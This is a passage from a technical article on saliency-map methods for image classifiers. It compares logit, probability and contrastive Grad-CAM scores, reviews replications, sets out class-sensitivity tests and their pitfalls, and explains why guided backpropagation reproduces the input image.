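In Wang and Wang's opening example, a network gave an image of a seabird a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for "black footed albatross". The logit-based Grad-CAM maps for both species highlighted the bird. Wang and Wang then blurred the regions that the albatross map marked as negative, which should make "albatross" more likely. The albatross probability fell below 0.05 when they used the logit map and rose to 0.835 when they used the weighted contrast.

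Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the larger experiment behind this example. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on the 200 bird species and selected photographs whose runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the two leading classes, they kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive and blurred the rest, then did the same with the negative regions. They measured the relative probability of the class, which is its share of the two leading classes' combined probability.

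| Class and regions kept | Original photograph | Map from the logit | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive regions | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, negative regions | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up, positive regions | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Runner-up, negative regions | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the evidence for the runner-up class raised its relative probability from 0.288 to 0.461 with the logit map and to 0.759 with the weighted contrast. Wang and Wang had reported increases from 0.290 to 0.406 and 0.776, so the main result replicated well.

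In the last row, keeping only the regions that count against the runner-up should have made it less likely, but with the logit map it became more likely. Blurring much of a bird probably pushes the probabilities of two similar species towards an even split, whichever part is blurred, and that may account for much of what the logit maps achieved. Only the weighted contrast moved the runner-up's probability in the right direction both times.

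Eriksson and colleagues also found several errors in the original paper. In one experiment, Wang and Wang nudged every pixel slightly in the direction of the map's sign and recorded the change in the output. They published the wrong formula for limiting the nudges and gave the limit as 0.001, when they had used 0.003. They also did not mention that their VGG-16 contained batch normalization layers, which rescale the activations and change the results. The seabird in the opening example was mislabeled. After correcting the formula, Eriksson and colleagues confirmed that nudges along the weighted or max contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy, while nudges along the logit map or the mean contrast raised the logit.

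They could not reproduce the look of Wang and Wang's heatmaps. Their own had much larger negative areas, and Wang and Wang had not described how they drew the maps. The method also worked unevenly on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Most of the Grad-CAM maps for these networks had no visible relation to the image. A method that traces the network's attention back to the input did better. In an image of a plate of food, it marked the noodles for "pad thai" and the rice for a rice dish.

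The experiment has two limitations. Eriksson and colleagues point out that a map computed from the probability can be expected to do well when the probability is also the measure of success. They also selected photographs on which the network was undecided, as Wang and Wang had done. When they used the photographs on which the runner-up had a probability below 0.1, the top class started with a probability of 0.985. Keeping its positive regions left it at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. When there is no strong rival to subtract, the maps of the many weak rivals largely cancel out, so the weighted contrast comes close to the ordinary map.

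### Training the final layer with a different loss

Another remedy is to train the network with binary cross-entropy, which leaves no free common term in the logits. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and turns each logit into its own probability, $1/(1+e^{-S_c})$. Adding the same amount to every logit changes these probabilities, so the loss is not shift-invariant.

Gairola and colleagues took networks with fixed weights and trained only a new final layer, once with each loss. They then computed maps for pictures in a grid, as in their bighorn example, and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the correct picture. With LRP, the share rose from 52% to 92% for a network pretrained with DINO and from 50% to 80% for one pretrained with MoCov2, both of which learn from unlabelled pictures. For CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, it rose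 from 19% to 51%. The results for a ResNet-50 trained with class labels were as follows.

| Method | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 9% | 32% |
| Gradient times input | 10% | 18% |
| Grad-CAM | 16% | 42% |

The network trained with labels had almost the same accuracy as before, 75.6% compared with 75.5%. The standard ResNet-50 networks pretrained without labels lost 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and Grad-CAM and gradient times input did not improve consistently on them.

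Gairola and colleagues suspect that shift-invariance causes the poorer maps under cross-entropy. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because the two losses also differ in other ways. For example, binary cross-entropy trains each class against a fixed standard instead of against the other classes. Whatever the cause, changing a single layer greatly improved many of the maps.

This helps someone who is still training a classifier, but not someone who has to explain one already in use. Oh and Noh propose a compromise in which the original final layer makes the prediction and a second one, trained with binary cross-entropy, supplies the map. On bird species with a ResNet-50, masking the picture with the second layer's Grad-CAM map lowered the class score by 19.07% on average, compared with 46.38% with the original layer's map. Grad-CAM's success rate at finding objects in ImageNet pictures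 rose from 37.04% to 44.68% with VGG-16 but fell from 41.14% to 40.34% with ResNet-50. A more basic problem is that the map comes from a layer that took no part in the decision, so it cannot show why the original layer chose the class.

### The case for logits

The gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the network is confident. At $P_t = 0.999$, the factor $P_t(1-P_t)$ is about 0.001. Rescaling the map can undo this in principle, but rounding may reduce the factor to zero first. In single precision, $P_t$ rounds to exactly 1 once the target logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of the other logits by more than about 17. Srinivas and Fleuret add that random noise left over from training can easily dominate gradients this small. Because the gradients can vanish in this way, Lerma and Lucas accept logits for Grad-CAM, although they otherwise favour probabilities.

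They also tried the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient is $\nabla P_t / P_t$, which for any one picture is the same map multiplied by a constant, and their Grad-CAM maps indeed looked almost the same. The factor $1 - P_t$ remains, so the gradient still vanishes for a confident prediction. The log-odds of the class do not have this problem:

$$\log\frac{P_t}{1-P_t} = S_t - \log\sum_{s\neq t} e^{S_s}$$

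Their gradient is exactly the weighted contrast, with no extra factor. A program can compute the right-hand side directly from the logits, without handling a probability close to 1. Vanishing gradients are therefore a reason to avoid the raw probability, but the contrast can still be used.

A better argument for logits is that it is often reasonable to look for all the evidence for a class, even evidence shared with other classes. Someone who wants to know where a network finds evidence of a boxer may want to see the whole dog, including the fur it shares with a mastiff. A contrast removes or plays down that fur, and the result depends on which other classes the network can predict. Wang and Wang themselves conclude that logit maps are better at locating objects and probability maps at contrasting classes. Logits also do better on a benchmark with planted triggers, described later. Cai (2025),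 in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, sees advantages and limitations in both scores and proposes a third, intended to overcome the limitations.

### Which score to use

A saliency map meant to explain why a network chose one class over a particular alternative should use the difference between their logits. Terms common to both logits cancel, the gradient does not vanish merely because the network is confident, and the user knows which alternative the map refers to. For a misclassified picture, the natural pair is the predicted class and the correct one, even if the network gave the correct one almost no probability. In that case, the weighted contrast would hardly reflect the correct class.

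If no single alternative stands out, the log-odds compare the target with all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. The probability itself suits methods such as integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Lerma and Lucas recommend it there because the gradient may not vanish along the whole path, even if it vanishes at the photograph.

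The logit is the right choice for finding everything that raises a class's score, as long as nobody reads the map as explaining why the network scored other classes lower. The logit is also safer to use in networks trained with binary cross-entropy, or with a single output for a yes-or-no decision, because there it is already the log-odds of "yes" against "no".

For a difference between classes, the software should keep the signs of the values and leave out Grad-CAM's final ReLU if the user also wants to see the evidence for the other class. The caption should name the score and, for a difference, both classes, since a map labelled only "boxer" could explain a class score, a probability or a difference.

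## Testing class sensitivity: the procedure and its pitfalls

A class-sensitivity test computes maps of one photograph for two target classes and measures how similar they are. The result depends on the choice of classes, the processing of the maps and the measure of similarity, so a method can fail with one set of choices and pass with another. The test has six steps:

1. Fix the photograph and the trained network. Switch off anything random inside the network, such as dropout, which disables units at random during training.
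2. Choose two target classes by a rule that works for every photograph, for example the classes with the highest and the lowest score.
3. Compute a map for each class with the same method, layer, kind of score and processing. If the method uses random numbers, as SmoothGrad does when it averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, use the same ones for both maps.
4. Measure the similarity of the two maps, once with their signs and once in the form that readers will see.
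5. Repeat this for several hundred photographs or more, and look at the spread of the results as well as the average.
6. Run the same program on control maps whose result is known in advance, and measure how much the map for one class changes when the photograph changes slightly.

Changing only the layer in step 3 can reverse the outcome. In *CASE*, Grad-CAM passed at the last convolutional layer of a DenseNet and failed at its final normalization layer. The choice of photographs in step 5 also matters. *CASE* sampled 1,000 for each network and dataset but kept only those that the network classified correctly. This excludes misclassified photographs, for which a user is most likely to want a second map.

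### Choosing the two classes

If the maps for the most and least likely classes are similar, shared evidence is unlikely to be the reason, so the similarity is strong evidence that the method ignores the class. Different maps are weaker evidence that the method is sensitive to class, because it may still be unable to separate two plausible classes.

A method can pass the test without locating any evidence. For example, a program could draw the edges in a photograph and multiply the drawing by the logit of the target class. The highest logit is positive and the lowest is usually negative, so the maps for those two classes would be negative multiples of each other, with a correlation of −1, even though they contain the same outlines. The logits of the two most likely classes are usually both positive, so their maps would have a correlation of +1.

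**Comparing the true class with a random one** is known as the Random Logit test. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) credits it to Sixt and colleagues, who applied it to modified backpropagation. It covers many more combinations of classes than the other rules, but some of the random classes will be closely related to the true one. About 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so if the picture shows a dog, roughly one draw in eight gives another breed. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) uses the test on a network that infers the decade from a map of temperatures, where a random draw may pick the neighbouring decade. Repeating the test with new draws shows how much the average depends on such cases.

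Some versions of Random Logit start from the true class and others from the predicted class, which can differ. In an example from Rebuffi and colleagues, the network's top class for a photograph of a fence was "Cardigan Welsh corgi".

Comparing the maps for the classifier's first- and second-ranked classes can expose a method that only separates classes with positive logits from classes with negative ones, such as the edge-drawing program. Some overlap between the two maps may be correct, so it helps to sort the pairs by how closely related their classes are. *CASE* states that maps for "airplane" and "barbell" should differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle". If similarity is equally high for related and unrelated classes, shared evidence is unlikely to explain it.

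A fourth choice is possible when a photograph contains two labelled objects, such as the dog and the cat. The evidence for the two is probably in different places, but someone has to label the objects.

### Measuring similarity

Pearson correlation measures whether two maps rise and fall together across the pixels. It is 1 if they differ only in brightness and contrast, and −1 if one is the negative of the other. Spearman correlation does the same after replacing each value with its rank. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, so a larger value means the maps differ more. Top-pixel overlap is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that two maps have in common.

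The three-pixel network of the previous section shows how these measures give different results. Its logit maps were $(2, 0, 3)$ for "cat" and $(0, 2, 3)$ for "dog". Increasing the common term in both logits changed the maps to $(2, 0, 13)$ and $(0, 2, 13)$ without changing any probability. The contrastive maps were $(2, -2, 0)$ and $(-2, 2, 0)$ in both cases.

| Measure | Logit maps, common term 3 | Logit maps, common term 13 | Contrastive maps with signs | Contrastive maps, absolute values |
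|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.98 | −1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.14 | 0.96 | −1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 0 |
| Overlap of the top two pixels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Spearman correlation stays at 0.5 because pixel $c$ already had the highest rank in both logit maps, so a larger value cannot raise its rank. A huge common term therefore does not distort the correlation, but the correlation also does not reveal it. In both heatmaps of the second pair, a reader would see almost nothing except pixel $c$.

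Rank correlation has another problem on full-sized maps, because every background pixel counts as much as a highlighted one. If two maps highlight completely different regions, each covering 5% of the picture, but rank all the other pixels in the same order, their Spearman correlation can still be about 0.8. This happens when each map's highlighted pixels are spread evenly through the other's background ranking. The overlap of the top 5% is zero, which better matches how someone who looks only at the bright parts of a heatmap would compare the two.

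The Euclidean distance between the logit maps does not change either, because the common term cancels when one map is subtracted from the other. But if the program first rescales each map to a maximum of 1, as display software often does, the distance falls from 0.94 to 0.22.

The last two columns show that the most damaging mistake is discarding the signs of the contrastive maps, which turns the greatest possible difference into complete agreement. Keeping only the positive values, as the final ReLU in Grad-CAM does, gives $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$, with a Pearson correlation of −0.5. If a published heatmap will show absolute values, the failure is real for its readers, but showing the signs may be enough to fix it.

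**Structural similarity** (SSIM) was designed for comparing pictures and needs more than three pixels. It slides a small window over both maps and computes, at each position,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average values of the two maps in the window, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ their covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Unlike a correlation over all pixels, SSIM reflects local patterns such as edges.

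The constants in SSIM can produce false failures. The usual choice for $C_2$ is 0.0009, which suits maps with values up to 1, but raw gradients are often much smaller. If two unrelated maps each have a variance of 0.000001, the factor that contains the variances is $0.0009/0.000902 \approx 0.998$, so the maps score as nearly identical. Empty background also raises the score, because two blank windows score 1. Users of SSIM should therefore set the constants to match the range of the maps, and should not compare scores between methods that leave different amounts of the picture blank.

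### A large distance between maps that ignore the class

*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* shows how an average distance can mislead. The paper introduces MIP-IN, a method that trains an inverse for each layer of a network and uses these inverses to send the class score back through the network. To compare MIP-IN with seven other methods, the researchers picked two ImageNet classes at random (981 and 589), computed maps for both on 1,000 pictures with a VGG19 network, and averaged the Euclidean distances between each picture's two maps. The distances were much larger for MIP-IN, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LRP than for DeconvNet and guided backpropagation.

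Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, also had a larger distance than those two, but after looking at individual pictures, the researchers concluded that it was insensitive to the class. For some pictures, its two maps were almost the same and the distance was zero. For others, one class had a negative logit and a blank map, while the other had a positive logit and a normal map. The distance between a blank map and a normal one is large, but here it reflected only the sign of the logit. Averaging the distances hid these two groups of pictures, which a histogram would have shown.

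Using the same two classes for every picture is another weakness. Most pictures contain neither class, so the test mainly compares maps for absent objects, and an unusual pair could affect all 1,000 results.

### The scores of common methods

Rebuffi and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class. For each image, they computed saliency maps for the most likely and least likely classes at several layers of a VGG-16 network, enlarged the maps to 224 × 224 pixels and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two classes' maps.

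Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation both scored close to 1 at every layer. Excitation backpropagation distributes the class score downwards in shares, like LRP, but only through positive weights. Contrastive excitation backpropagation came closest to 0. It subtracts a second map, computed for an artificial "not this class" unit that has the class's weights with their signs reversed.

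Grad-CAM scored below 0, and so did two methods that sum signed values over the channels at each position. One uses the gradients, and the other uses the gradients times the activations. For all three methods, therefore, the maps for the most and least likely classes tended to be opposites.

Li and colleagues ran the test with Pearson correlation on COCO and PASCAL VOC, whose photographs often contain several objects. The table shows their averages over both collections and two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Occlusion slides a grey square across the picture, as Zeiler and Fergus did, and maps the changes in the class score. RISE hides random parts of the picture with masks, then adds up the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked picture. The last column gives the largest change they found in the map for one class when they slightly altered a photograph, measured on a small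 random sample of pictures. A lower number means a more stable map.

| Method | Correlation between the two classes | Change after a slight alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.990 | 0.041 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.516 | 0.116 |
| Gradient map | 0.461 | 0.168 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.226 | 0.021 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 | 0.014 |
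| RISE | −0.239 | 0.002 |

In both experiments, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map regardless of class. For one COCO picture, its maps for "cat", the most likely class, and "bed", the least likely, were almost identical. The better methods ranked differently in the two experiments. Contrastive excitation backpropagation scored closest to 0 in the experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues, while Grad-CAM scored closest to 0 in the one by Li and colleagues. The experiments used different measures and pictures, and some of the networks also differed, so their scores can't be compared directly.

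### Is a negative score a fault?

Rebuffi and colleagues want scores close to 0, because an uninformative map for the least likely class would be unrelated to the map for the top class, while Li and colleagues accept any score at or below 0.

The argument for 0 holds for maps that show only evidence for a class, but a signed map also shows evidence against it. In an image of a corgi, the face can count for "corgi" and against "black widow spider", so a faithful map would be positive there for the first class and negative for the second. Rebuffi and colleagues explain the negative scores this way. When a method adds up signed values, each channel counts for or against the class, and the network has learned to treat the two classes as opposites.

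Choosing the least likely class makes such opposition more likely, because that class is by definition the one that the picture's features count against most. When the scores are probabilities, hiding the evidence for the top class also leaves more probability for the other classes. In the example from Li and colleagues, Occlusion and RISE highlighted complementary regions for the two classes.

A negative score therefore doesn't count for or against a method. Two maps with a correlation of −1 contain the same information, since reversing the signs of one gives the other. Such a score also doesn't mean that the evidence lies in different places. The correlation can reach −1 when both maps mark the same region with opposite signs, whereas two maps that highlight separate regions, each covering 5% of the picture, and are blank elsewhere have a Pearson correlation of only −0.05. It makes sense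 to use the test to reject methods with scores near 1, but not to rank the remaining methods by how far below 0 they score.

### Controls

Saliency maps made without a network can be used to check a class-sensitivity test for programming errors. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert et al., 2023) included three such maps in its comparison of 14 ways of evaluating saliency maps: random noise, the output of an edge detector, and a bright spot in the centre of the picture. The edge detector's output and the central spot are the same for every class, so if the test doesn't give them the score for identical maps, the program has an error.

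Noise has the opposite result. If the program draws new noise for each class, the two maps are unrelated and score close to 0, which Rebuffi and colleagues regard as ideal. Noise is therefore almost unbeatable on this test, whereas in most evaluations a method should do better than noise. The score also depends on how the program generates the noise. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) creates one random map per picture and compares it with the maps from every method. Reusing that map for both classes in a class-sensitivity test would give a score of 1.

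**Stability.** A method whose maps change at random will pass the test, so low similarity between classes is evidence of class sensitivity only if maps for the same class stay similar. To check this, one adds a little noise to the photograph, confirms that the network's scores have hardly changed, and computes the map for the same class again. Li and colleagues measured the largest Euclidean distance between such maps. They found that the result depends strongly on the amount of noise, and that the methods' ranking changes as the noise increases.

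It is easier to interpret the result if both comparisons use the same measure of similarity:

$$\text{gap} = \text{similarity within a class} - \text{similarity between classes}$$

The gap is about $0 - 0 = 0$ for a method that draws new noise for every map, and about $1 - 1 = 0$ for an edge detector. It is clearly positive for a method whose maps are stable and depend on the class. In the results of Li and colleagues, RISE had the lowest correlation between classes and the most stable maps, so instability probably doesn't explain its low correlation. The gradient map was the least stable, so noise may account for part of the difference between its score and that of guided backpropagation. The gap does not detect the program that multiplies an edge drawing by the logit, which would reach $1 - (-1) = 2$ on the most and least likely classes and can be detected only with a different choice of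 classes.

**Blank maps.** Grad-CAM's final ReLU can set the whole map to zero for an unlikely class. A blank map may be correct, since the image may contain no evidence for that class, but it causes problems for every measure. Correlation with a constant map is undefined, and some programs return 0 without warning. The distance to a normal map is large, as with Deep Taylor decomposition. The top 5% of a blank map is whatever the sorting routine lists first. Blank maps should be counted and reported separately.

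**Chance overlap.** The top 5% of a 224 × 224 map is about 2,509 of its 50,176 pixels. Two unrelated random selections of that size share about 125 pixels, or 5% of each selection. *CASE* sets a much higher threshold of 50% and tests whether the median overlap is below it, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume a normal distribution. A method can therefore pass even if its two maps share far more pixels than chance would produce. A nonsignificant result does not prove that the median overlap is above 50%.

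The overlap expected by chance grows with the selection, from 5% for the top 5% of pixels to 15% for the top 15%. *CASE* also found that overlap rose with the size of the selection. Scores for different sizes become more comparable after a correction for chance, where $o$ is the overlap and $p$ the selected share of the picture:

$$o' = \frac{o - p}{1 - p}$$

An overlap of 50% becomes 0.47 for the top 5% and 0.41 for the top 15%.

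Real maps overlap more than random selections because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. Comparing maps of different photographs gives a better estimate of chance overlap. If the "boxer" map of one photograph overlaps as much with a map of an unrelated photograph as with the "tiger cat" map of the same photograph, the overlap between the two class maps may reflect only where objects usually are.

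Similarity scores between coarse maps vary more by chance. The top 5% of a Grad-CAM map is about ten cells for a VGG network (14 × 14 cells) and two or three for a ResNet50 (7 × 7 cells). Even if the cells are independent, the correlation between unrelated maps has a standard deviation of about 0.07 with 196 cells and 0.14 with 49. Enlarging the map to 50,176 pixels adds no information, so a statistical test should treat each photograph, not each pixel, as one observation.

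**Direction of the change.** A test on artificial pictures can check whether the map changes in the right way. *ConEx* (2026) describes such a test for FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds assembled from known parts. For each picture, the test picks two classes, each associated with a different pair of the bird's parts. It then checks whether each pair receives more importance in the map for its own class than in the map for the other. A correct method scores 1, and a method that returns identical maps scores 0. Noise scores 0.5 on average, so it no longer passes. The edge drawing multiplied by a logit also scores 0.5, because one of its maps is stronger everywhere. The test requires pictures whose parts are known, which is rarely the case for ordinary photographs.

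### Software

Several libraries include a version of the test, and their scores are not interchangeable.

MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, has a function that calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the maps for the most and least likely classes. It returns $(1 - \rho)/2$, so a higher score means greater sensitivity. Identical maps score 0, unrelated maps 0.5 and opposite maps 1. Converted to this scale, the averages from Li and colleagues would be 0.005 for guided backpropagation, 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.62 for RISE. The ideal of Rebuffi and colleagues corresponds to 0.5, the middle of the scale. The function accepts only one photograph at a time, so the user has to write the loop over a larger set and add the controls.

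Quantus, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, offers the Random Logit metric. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) notes that the metric uses SSIM by default, so lower scores are better. The paper uses it to check whether maps depend on the target class, not to measure faithfulness. Quantus also includes other functions for comparing maps, such as the squared difference. If a user switches to that one, higher scores mean greater sensitivity.

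Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that results can change significantly depending on how the maps are normalized and whether their signs are kept. They recommend including a random explanation as a control, and note that the metrics' inventors have not verified the toolkit's implementations. A report should give the kind of detail found in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which states that its experiments switch off the toolkit's conversion to absolute values for every metric except one.

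For each picture, Xplique's *Random Logit Metric* compares the saliency map for the true class with the map for one other class chosen at random. It returns only the average SSIM, so users who want to see the spread have to compute the similarity for each picture separately. The random seed defaults to 42, so unless the user changes it, repeated runs draw the same classes and don't show how much the result depends on the draw.

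## Why guided backpropagation and DeconvNet redraw the image

Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for the most and least likely classes in both experiments of the previous section. *SmoothGrad* found the same problem on pictures with at least two recognisable objects. It scaled the maps for two classes to between 0 and 1 and subtracted one from the other. Guided backpropagation separated the objects least, and the paper left the reason as an open question, although earlier work had already explained much of it.

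### What the forward pass leaves behind

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, treat a map as a function of two inputs:

$$M = F(e, r)$$

The vector $e$ selects the neuron to explain, for instance the logit of "boxer". The other input, $r$, consists of the ReLU masks and pooling switches stored during the forward pass. Convolutional and fully connected layers add nothing to $r$, because running them backwards requires only their weights. Changing the target class changes $e$ but not $r$.

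To see how much $e$ matters, Mahendran and Vedaldi passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept $r$ fixed and started the backward pass from the most active neuron, then from a randomly chosen neuron, then from a mixture of all the neurons, weighted by random positive numbers. They did this for the gradient, for DeconvNet and for a combination they call DeSaliNet, which treats ReLUs exactly as guided backpropagation does. The choice of neurons barely changed the pictures, especially when the backward pass started at the class logits.

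The result undermines a common way of using DeconvNet. Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, then ran DeconvNet on those photographs to see what the neuron detects. If the neuron responds to dog faces, the selected photographs contain dog faces, and a method that redraws its input will show dog faces no matter which neuron it starts from.

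The masks and switches contain enough information to redraw a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct the picture from a classifier's output together with the masks, the switches, or both. With both, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone. They compare this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The phase gives the position of each wave, and the picture's edges are still recognisable if the positions are kept but the strengths are randomised. Masks and switches likewise record where filters responded, but not how strongly.

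They also tested eight versions of the backward pass, which differed in whether they used the switches and how they treated the ReLUs. Edges appeared only in the versions that set negative values in the backward signal to zero, as DeconvNet and guided backpropagation do. The switches made the edges only slightly clearer.

### Finding an object without knowing its class

In a second experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to cut out the main object in 4,276 photographs. They computed each map for the class with the highest logit and passed it to GrabCut, a program that extends a rough guess to a full outline by comparing colours. They scored the results by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the result and the true object divided by the total area the two cover.

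| Starting point for GrabCut | IoU with AlexNet (%) | IoU with VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 57.07 | 56.33 |
| DeSaliNet | 55.57 | 56.25 |
| DeconvNet | 48.26 | 48.16 |
| Fixed blob in the centre | 46.27 | 46.27 |

An earlier method, which also had bounding boxes for 60,000 training pictures, reached 57.3%. GrabCut accounts for part of each score, since even a blob that doesn't depend on the photograph reaches 46.27%.

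The photographs came from 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned. The other 230 had no correct logit, so their maps were computed for some other class, yet the maps still located objects well enough to give these averages. The top class may often have been closely related to the missing one, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the maps would find the object whichever class was chosen. Together with the swapped neurons, it suggests that the gradient and DeSaliNet mark whatever foreground object the network responded to. DeconvNet's maps hardly marked the object at all, since they covered the picture almost evenly and scored close to the blob.

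### Why random filters return the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) derive mathematically why these methods redraw the image, starting with an untrained network. They use the term "backward ReLU" for the step that removes negative values from the signal as it travels back through the network. Computing the true gradient does not include this step.

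Their network has three layers: the input, a convolutional layer with $N$ filters followed by a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. The convolution cuts the photograph into $J$ overlapping patches $y_j$ and compares each with every filter $w_i$. The logit of class $c$ is

$$S_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} V^c_{ij}\,\max(0,\; w_i^\top y_j)$$

All filter values and all weights $V^c_{ij}$ are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. For simplicity, let its standard deviation be 1. Up to a scaling factor, guided backpropagation then gives

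$$M_c = \sum_{j} P_j^\top \sum_{i} \max(0,\, V^c_{ij})\; w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y_j > 0]$$

where $P_j^\top$ puts a patch back in its place in the picture. The class enters only through the weights $V^c_{ij}$. For a single patch, the sum over the filters works as follows:

1. The forward mask keeps the filters that responded positively to the patch, about half of them. If we think of patches and filters as arrows, these filters point at least slightly in the direction of the patch.
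2. Each of these filters is the sum of a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The parts along the patch all point the same way. The parts at right angles point in random directions.
3. The backward ReLU removes the negative weights, so the sum only ever adds filters and never subtracts them.
4. The parts along the patch therefore accumulate in proportion to $N$, while the parts at right angles largely cancel and grow only like $\sqrt{N}$. With enough filters, the sum points in the direction of the patch.

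Putting all the patches back in place reproduces the photograph. The average contribution of one filter is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$$

The first factor, the average of $\max(0, V^c_{ij})$, is the same for every class because the weights of all classes come from the same distribution, so changing the class has almost no effect on the map. This is Theorem 1 of Nie and colleagues. Dividing by $\lVert y_j \rVert$ gives every patch the same strength, so the map matches the photograph only if the patches already had similar strengths, which the proof assumes. Otherwise, faint parts of the photograph come out too strong.

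According to the acknowledgements, Leon Sixt pointed out an error in the proof of this theorem, but they don't describe it. The published proof still has a slip. It treats a filter that the mask blocks as if it were projected onto the plane perpendicular to the patch, but the mask actually sets it to zero. Both versions average to zero, so the theorem holds. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) write in *When Explanations Lie* that their results agree with this analysis.

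### Why the gradient gives noise and DeconvNet needs pooling

The map reproduces the photograph only if the weights and the filters that pass the forward ReLU both have a nonzero average. The gradient is computed without a backward ReLU, so its weights are negative as often as positive. The filters' components along the image patch therefore cancel, as their other components do. By Theorem 2, the gradient map of this network is approximately random noise.

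DeconvNet has positive weights but no forward mask, so filters that point away from the patch are included as often as filters that point towards it. Their average is therefore zero, and the map is again noise.

Max pooling changes this for DeconvNet. The pooling layer comes after a ReLU, so the largest value in a window is positive unless all of them are zero. The switches therefore send the returning signal mostly to filters that responded positively, as the forward mask would have. The match is imperfect because pooling also drops positive values that were not the largest in their window, and it selects a zero when the window contains only zeros. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet's pictures.

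| Method in the random network | Average weight | Average of the filters that pass | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | zero | along the patch | noise |
| DeconvNet without pooling | positive | zero | noise |
| DeconvNet with max pooling | positive | roughly along the patch | photograph with artefacts |
| Guided backpropagation | positive | along the patch | photograph |

This fits the poor results that Springenberg and colleagues got from DeconvNet on a network trained without pooling. When they added max pooling to the trained network to obtain switches, guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches.

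The argument also requires small patches, because the number of filters needed for a given error grows with the number of values in a patch. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour picture, which cover 27 values, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit's patch is the whole picture, which has 150,528 values at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. As the argument predicts, guided backpropagation produced noise in a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even when Nie and colleagues shrank the picture to 64 × 64 pixels and used 70,000 units, the result was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

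### Deeper and trained networks

Nie and colleagues argue that in deep networks with random weights, the signal reaching the first convolutional layer is still approximately random with mean zero, so the three-layer result carries over. Their derivation ignores each weight's effect on whether its unit is active. That effect is small, but added up over many filters, it is what recovers the patch in the three-layer network. Including it makes the returning signal resemble the activations of the layer it reaches. Filters that responded strongly then receive larger weights, which should reproduce the photograph more clearly. The derivation is therefore loose, but the omission doesn't threaten the conclusion. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the fine details of a photograph of a tabby cat.

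The explanation is less exact for trained filters, which are no longer random. Many first-layer filters detect edges. A patch of even colour activates few of them, so the forward masks remove it from the map. Later layers remove more patches, including much of the background. The final map is a partial copy of the photograph, with sharp outlines where filters responded and little elsewhere. A linear edge detector gave a similar picture but kept more of the background.

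Nie and colleagues explain why this partial copy is the same for every class by looking at the first fully connected layer. They plotted the weights of two randomly chosen units and found nearly identical histograms. From this they infer that the backward pass produces almost the same picture whichever unit in the layer it starts from. Changing the class then changes only how these pictures are mixed, and since the backward ReLU prevents subtraction, every mixture looks the same.

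The histograms are weak support for this step because two units can have identical histograms and still assign their weights to different inputs. For example, the weights $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ have the same histogram but are exact opposites. More persuasive evidence comes from a direct check in which the trained convolutional layers were kept and the fully connected layers were given random weights. The guided map stayed almost the same, even though the weights that distinguish one class from another in VGG-16 are in the fully connected layers.

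### Ten thousand pictures and a panda

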